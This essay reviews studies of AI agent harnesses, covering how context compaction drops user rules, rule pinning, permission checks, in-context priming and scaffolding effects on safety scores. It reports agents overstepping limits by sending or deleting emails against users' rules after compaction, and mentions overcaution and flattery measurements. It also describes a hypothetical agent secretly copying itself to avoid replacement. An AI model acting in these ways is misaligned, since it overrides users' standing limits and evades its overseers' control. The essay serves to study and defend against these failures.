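2. The agent does other work until its context holds about 100,000 tokens.
3. The harness has a model summarize the history. One of the tested prompts, from Anthropic's documentation, asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A rule about email is none of these if nobody is currently writing one. The summary is under 1,000 tokens long and omits the rule.
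4. The user asks the agent to email Sarah about running late. The agent has one tool for drafting and another for sending, and it calls the one for sending.

Sending the email is a sensible response to what the model reads at step four. A better model would probably do the same, though it might have written a better summary at step three.

The researchers tested six rules of this kind by letting the model act freely with tools. These are the shares of responses that followed the rule, leaving out those that were too unclear to judge:

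| What the model read | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, rule never given | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule near the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history that contained the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if the user had never stated the rule. It followed the rule most often when the rule came right after a short summary, more often than when the whole history was kept.

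### How often summaries keep a rule

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used 15 rules, such as asking before acting, keeping a phone number out of files, searching the web before answering and using metric units. They put each rule at the start of 150 long histories, 50 of each of three kinds. After each history was compacted, GPT-5.4 judged whether the rule was still in the text. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

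On average, only 17% of the rules survived. That figure includes two methods that don't write summaries at all, one that keeps the last five turns and one that deletes individual words, and these retained almost nothing. The six summarizing setups average about 23%, with a very wide range. These are four of them:

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
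| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

(GPT-5.4-mini summarized histories of about 220,000 tokens, the other model about 100,000.)

OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, which probably explains its better results on tool use and research. The chat histories are an extreme test, because the researchers made each one by joining over a hundred separate conversations. Summaries are also most likely to drop rules from the start of a history. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, summaries of tool-use histories kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.

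*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether seven models followed nine rules before and after context compaction. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of runs. For rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, violations rose by 50 percentage points. For general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, they rose by only 6 points, since models often refuse such requests without being told to.

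Chen also separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An agent can therefore look trustworthy because its summarizer included the rules in the summary. The 30% figure is partly due to Chen's very short summaries. In a separate test, raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

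Newer systems may do better. Busch and colleagues gave standing rules to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents followed the rules in every reply of the ordinary sessions and in 74% to 99% of replies in the hard ones. But these were simple formatting rules, such as ending each reply with a certain line. Each reply that follows such a rule gives the model another example to copy, whereas obeying a ban on sending emails may leave no trace of the ban in the agent's recent work. Wang and colleagues similarly saw some rules survive in coding histories because the agent had restated them while working.

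### Keeping the sentence in the context

Telling the summarizer to keep every standing rule preserved more rules in the chat histories, but most still disappeared. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a Qwen3 model.

Storing the rules separately works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing rule into a list, which the harness added after every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and models then chose the compliant answer on 93% to 96% of multiple-choice questions about what to do next. The small model most often missed rules about actions (about 12% of them), which matter most in an inbox. It also only adds rules, so a rule the user has withdrawn might stay on the list.

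Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, puts the exact rule back after each compaction. This takes about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. Chen also checked three of the models for overcaution. With the rule pinned, they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the context. Putting the rule in the system message also worked, because the harness didn't compact that message, but users often can't edit it.

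Chen's agents faced a single forbidden request, while the agents in the inbox experiment had many chances to delete something. This may be why restating the rule left no violations in Chen's study and 13 in the inbox experiment. An agent that breaks a visible rule at 0.5% of steps (a made-up rate) has a 13% chance of breaking it at least once in 28 steps (1 − 0.995²⁸). A written rule may therefore be enough for a short task but not for a long one.

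### Enforcing the rule with a permission

A harness can instead hold every request to send or delete until the user approves it. The delete tool in the inbox experiment had no such check. Because that tool was the agent's only way to delete an email, a check would have prevented any unapproved deletion in the 30 sessions, even if the summary dropped the rule and the model requested a deletion.

The permission has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent deleted emails by running commands on a computer, so an approval button on one email tool wouldn't have stopped it. Yue would have had to give the agent an account that could read and label messages but not delete them.

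Permissions also have drawbacks. A person who has to approve 200 deletions one at a time may stop reading them, so it might be better to approve a complete list once. Some users don't want to be interrupted at all, and one of the 15 rules that Wang and colleagues tested is to stop asking for confirmation. A program can also check only what it can recognize in a request. It can compare an address with a list of allowed ones, but it can't easily enforce Chen's rule against emailing status reports, because that requires recognizing a status report.

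### Whether unrelated examples change a model's tone

Text in the context can also shift behaviour that no rule mentions. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, asked three Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. The prompt first gave five examples of someone asking for a number and receiving one. Each condition used a different kind of number, such as arbitrary numbers, lucky numbers, numbers linked to emergencies or codes used by extremists. Abram ran each condition 100 times and counted the dictators, villains and similar figures on the guest lists.

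The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, did not invite more of them after any set of numbers. Sonnet 4.6 invited more after every set, and after the extremist codes a few of its lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Opus 4.6, the largest, also invited more, but its increase was only a quarter to a half as large as Sonnet's.

Abram included arbitrary numbers and nonsense words to separate the effect of the format from that of the meaning. These look like the other examples but have no particular associations, so any shift they cause must come from the format, and any further shift after loaded numbers can be attributed to their meaning. Sonnet's lists became darker even after arbitrary or lucky numbers, so the format alone had some effect. The lists of Nazi leaders suggest that meaning had an effect too. The nonsense words were a poor control for the guest lists, because Sonnet copied them and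 answered with nonsense about 40% of the time.

The study has only one task and three models from one company, so it can't show that larger models are generally more susceptible. Abram's explanation is that Haiku lacks the necessary cultural associations, but the experiment didn't test this. The prompt also presented the numbers as examples of how the assistant answers, which makes them more relevant than they look. A model could reasonably infer from a series of extremist codes what kind of character it was supposed to play. Producing an unpleasant guest list also doesn't show that a model would act badly as an agent.

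Still, permission checks would not catch a change like this, because the model never requests a forbidden action. A developer would have to remove the examples or have someone review the output.

### Safety scores in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether a harness changes how safely a model answers. The study collected 62,808 responses from six models, of which 60,112 were usable, to questions about social bias, common misconceptions, flattery of the user's opinions, and which requests to refuse. Each model answered in four setups, and the share of safe answers was:

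- 75.9% when the model answered directly
- 75.1% in a ReAct loop with three simple tools
- 75.0% when a second agent criticized the answer before a final revision
- 68.6% with *map-reduce*, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines the results.

Much of the loss under map-reduce seems to come from information missing from the separate calls. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but splitting them usually removed the answer options. When Gringras restored the options on a sample of questions, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost. The fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

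The format of the question often mattered more than the harness. On matched questions, 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open answers didn't flatter the user. The two formats used different scoring methods, which may explain some of the gap. Within each format, a harness that included the full question in every call made almost no difference. On multiple choice, models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with or without it. On open questions, they gave 837 good answers with it and 843 without it.

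These averages hide large effects in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic, whose prompt told it to look for bias among other faults, lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer. In a separate test, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only how strongly the review instructions warned about bias. The strongest warnings lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, and made them more likely to answer that the question couldn't be settled.

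### Whether answers predict conduct

A harness could affect what agents do more than its small average effect on such questions suggests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answering a question about a situation differs from being in it in four ways: what the model reads, what it can do, how its surroundings respond, and how it processes all this.

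Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a questionnaire in which a model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. A real agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, an email about a new model version and a folder of deployment files. It would have to notice that the email concerns its own replacement and think of copying itself unprompted. So an agent might behave better than its answers because the idea never occurs to it, or worse because nothing in the situation looks like a moral test. They acknowledge that whether answers carry over to conduct is an open empirical question.

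Gringras's results can't show whether context or harness decides if an agent keeps to its limits, because all four benchmarks are questionnaires. The questions also made little use of the harness. Models in the ReAct loop called a tool in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had records, and the loop ended after one answer when they didn't. The choice of harness mattered more in Starace's tests on GAIA, where agents need tools.

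The experiments on lost rules include a more direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues tested the same six rules with multiple-choice questions and with free use of tools:

| What the model read | Multiple choice | Free use of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full history with the rule | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Summary | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 97.0% | 99.7% |

The questionnaire ranked the three contexts correctly but understated the harm from compaction. It offered two options, so a model that had lost the rule could still pick the right one about half the time. Both tests also involved only one decision. Neither test's results would have predicted that agents in the inbox experiment would delete emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the rule was restated.

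### Which limits belong outside the model

A limit belongs in the harness if a program can recognize a violation from the request itself, especially if the action is hard to undo. This is how I would divide some of the rules from these studies:

| Limit | What the harness can enforce | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing without approval | Hold each message until the user approves it | Whether the draft says the right thing |
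| No email outside the company | Check every recipient's address | Whether a colleague should see the contents |
| No purchase above $100 | Cap each payment | Whether the purchase is sensible |
| No deletions in the live database | Give the agent read-only access | Which data to look at |
| No disclosure of personal data | Block recognizable items, such as social security numbers | Indirect hints about a person |
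| Use primary sources, don't flatter | Very little | Almost everything |

Even when the harness enforces a limit through permissions, the written rule should stay in the context. An agent that knows it may only draft emails will write a draft, while one that has lost the rule may waste many steps on requests that the harness refuses.

Limits that need judgement depend mostly on the context, so the harness should put the rule back into it after every compaction. The harness can also have a second model review the output, but Gringras's critic shows that a reviewer instructed to look for bias can lead a model to abandon a correct answer.
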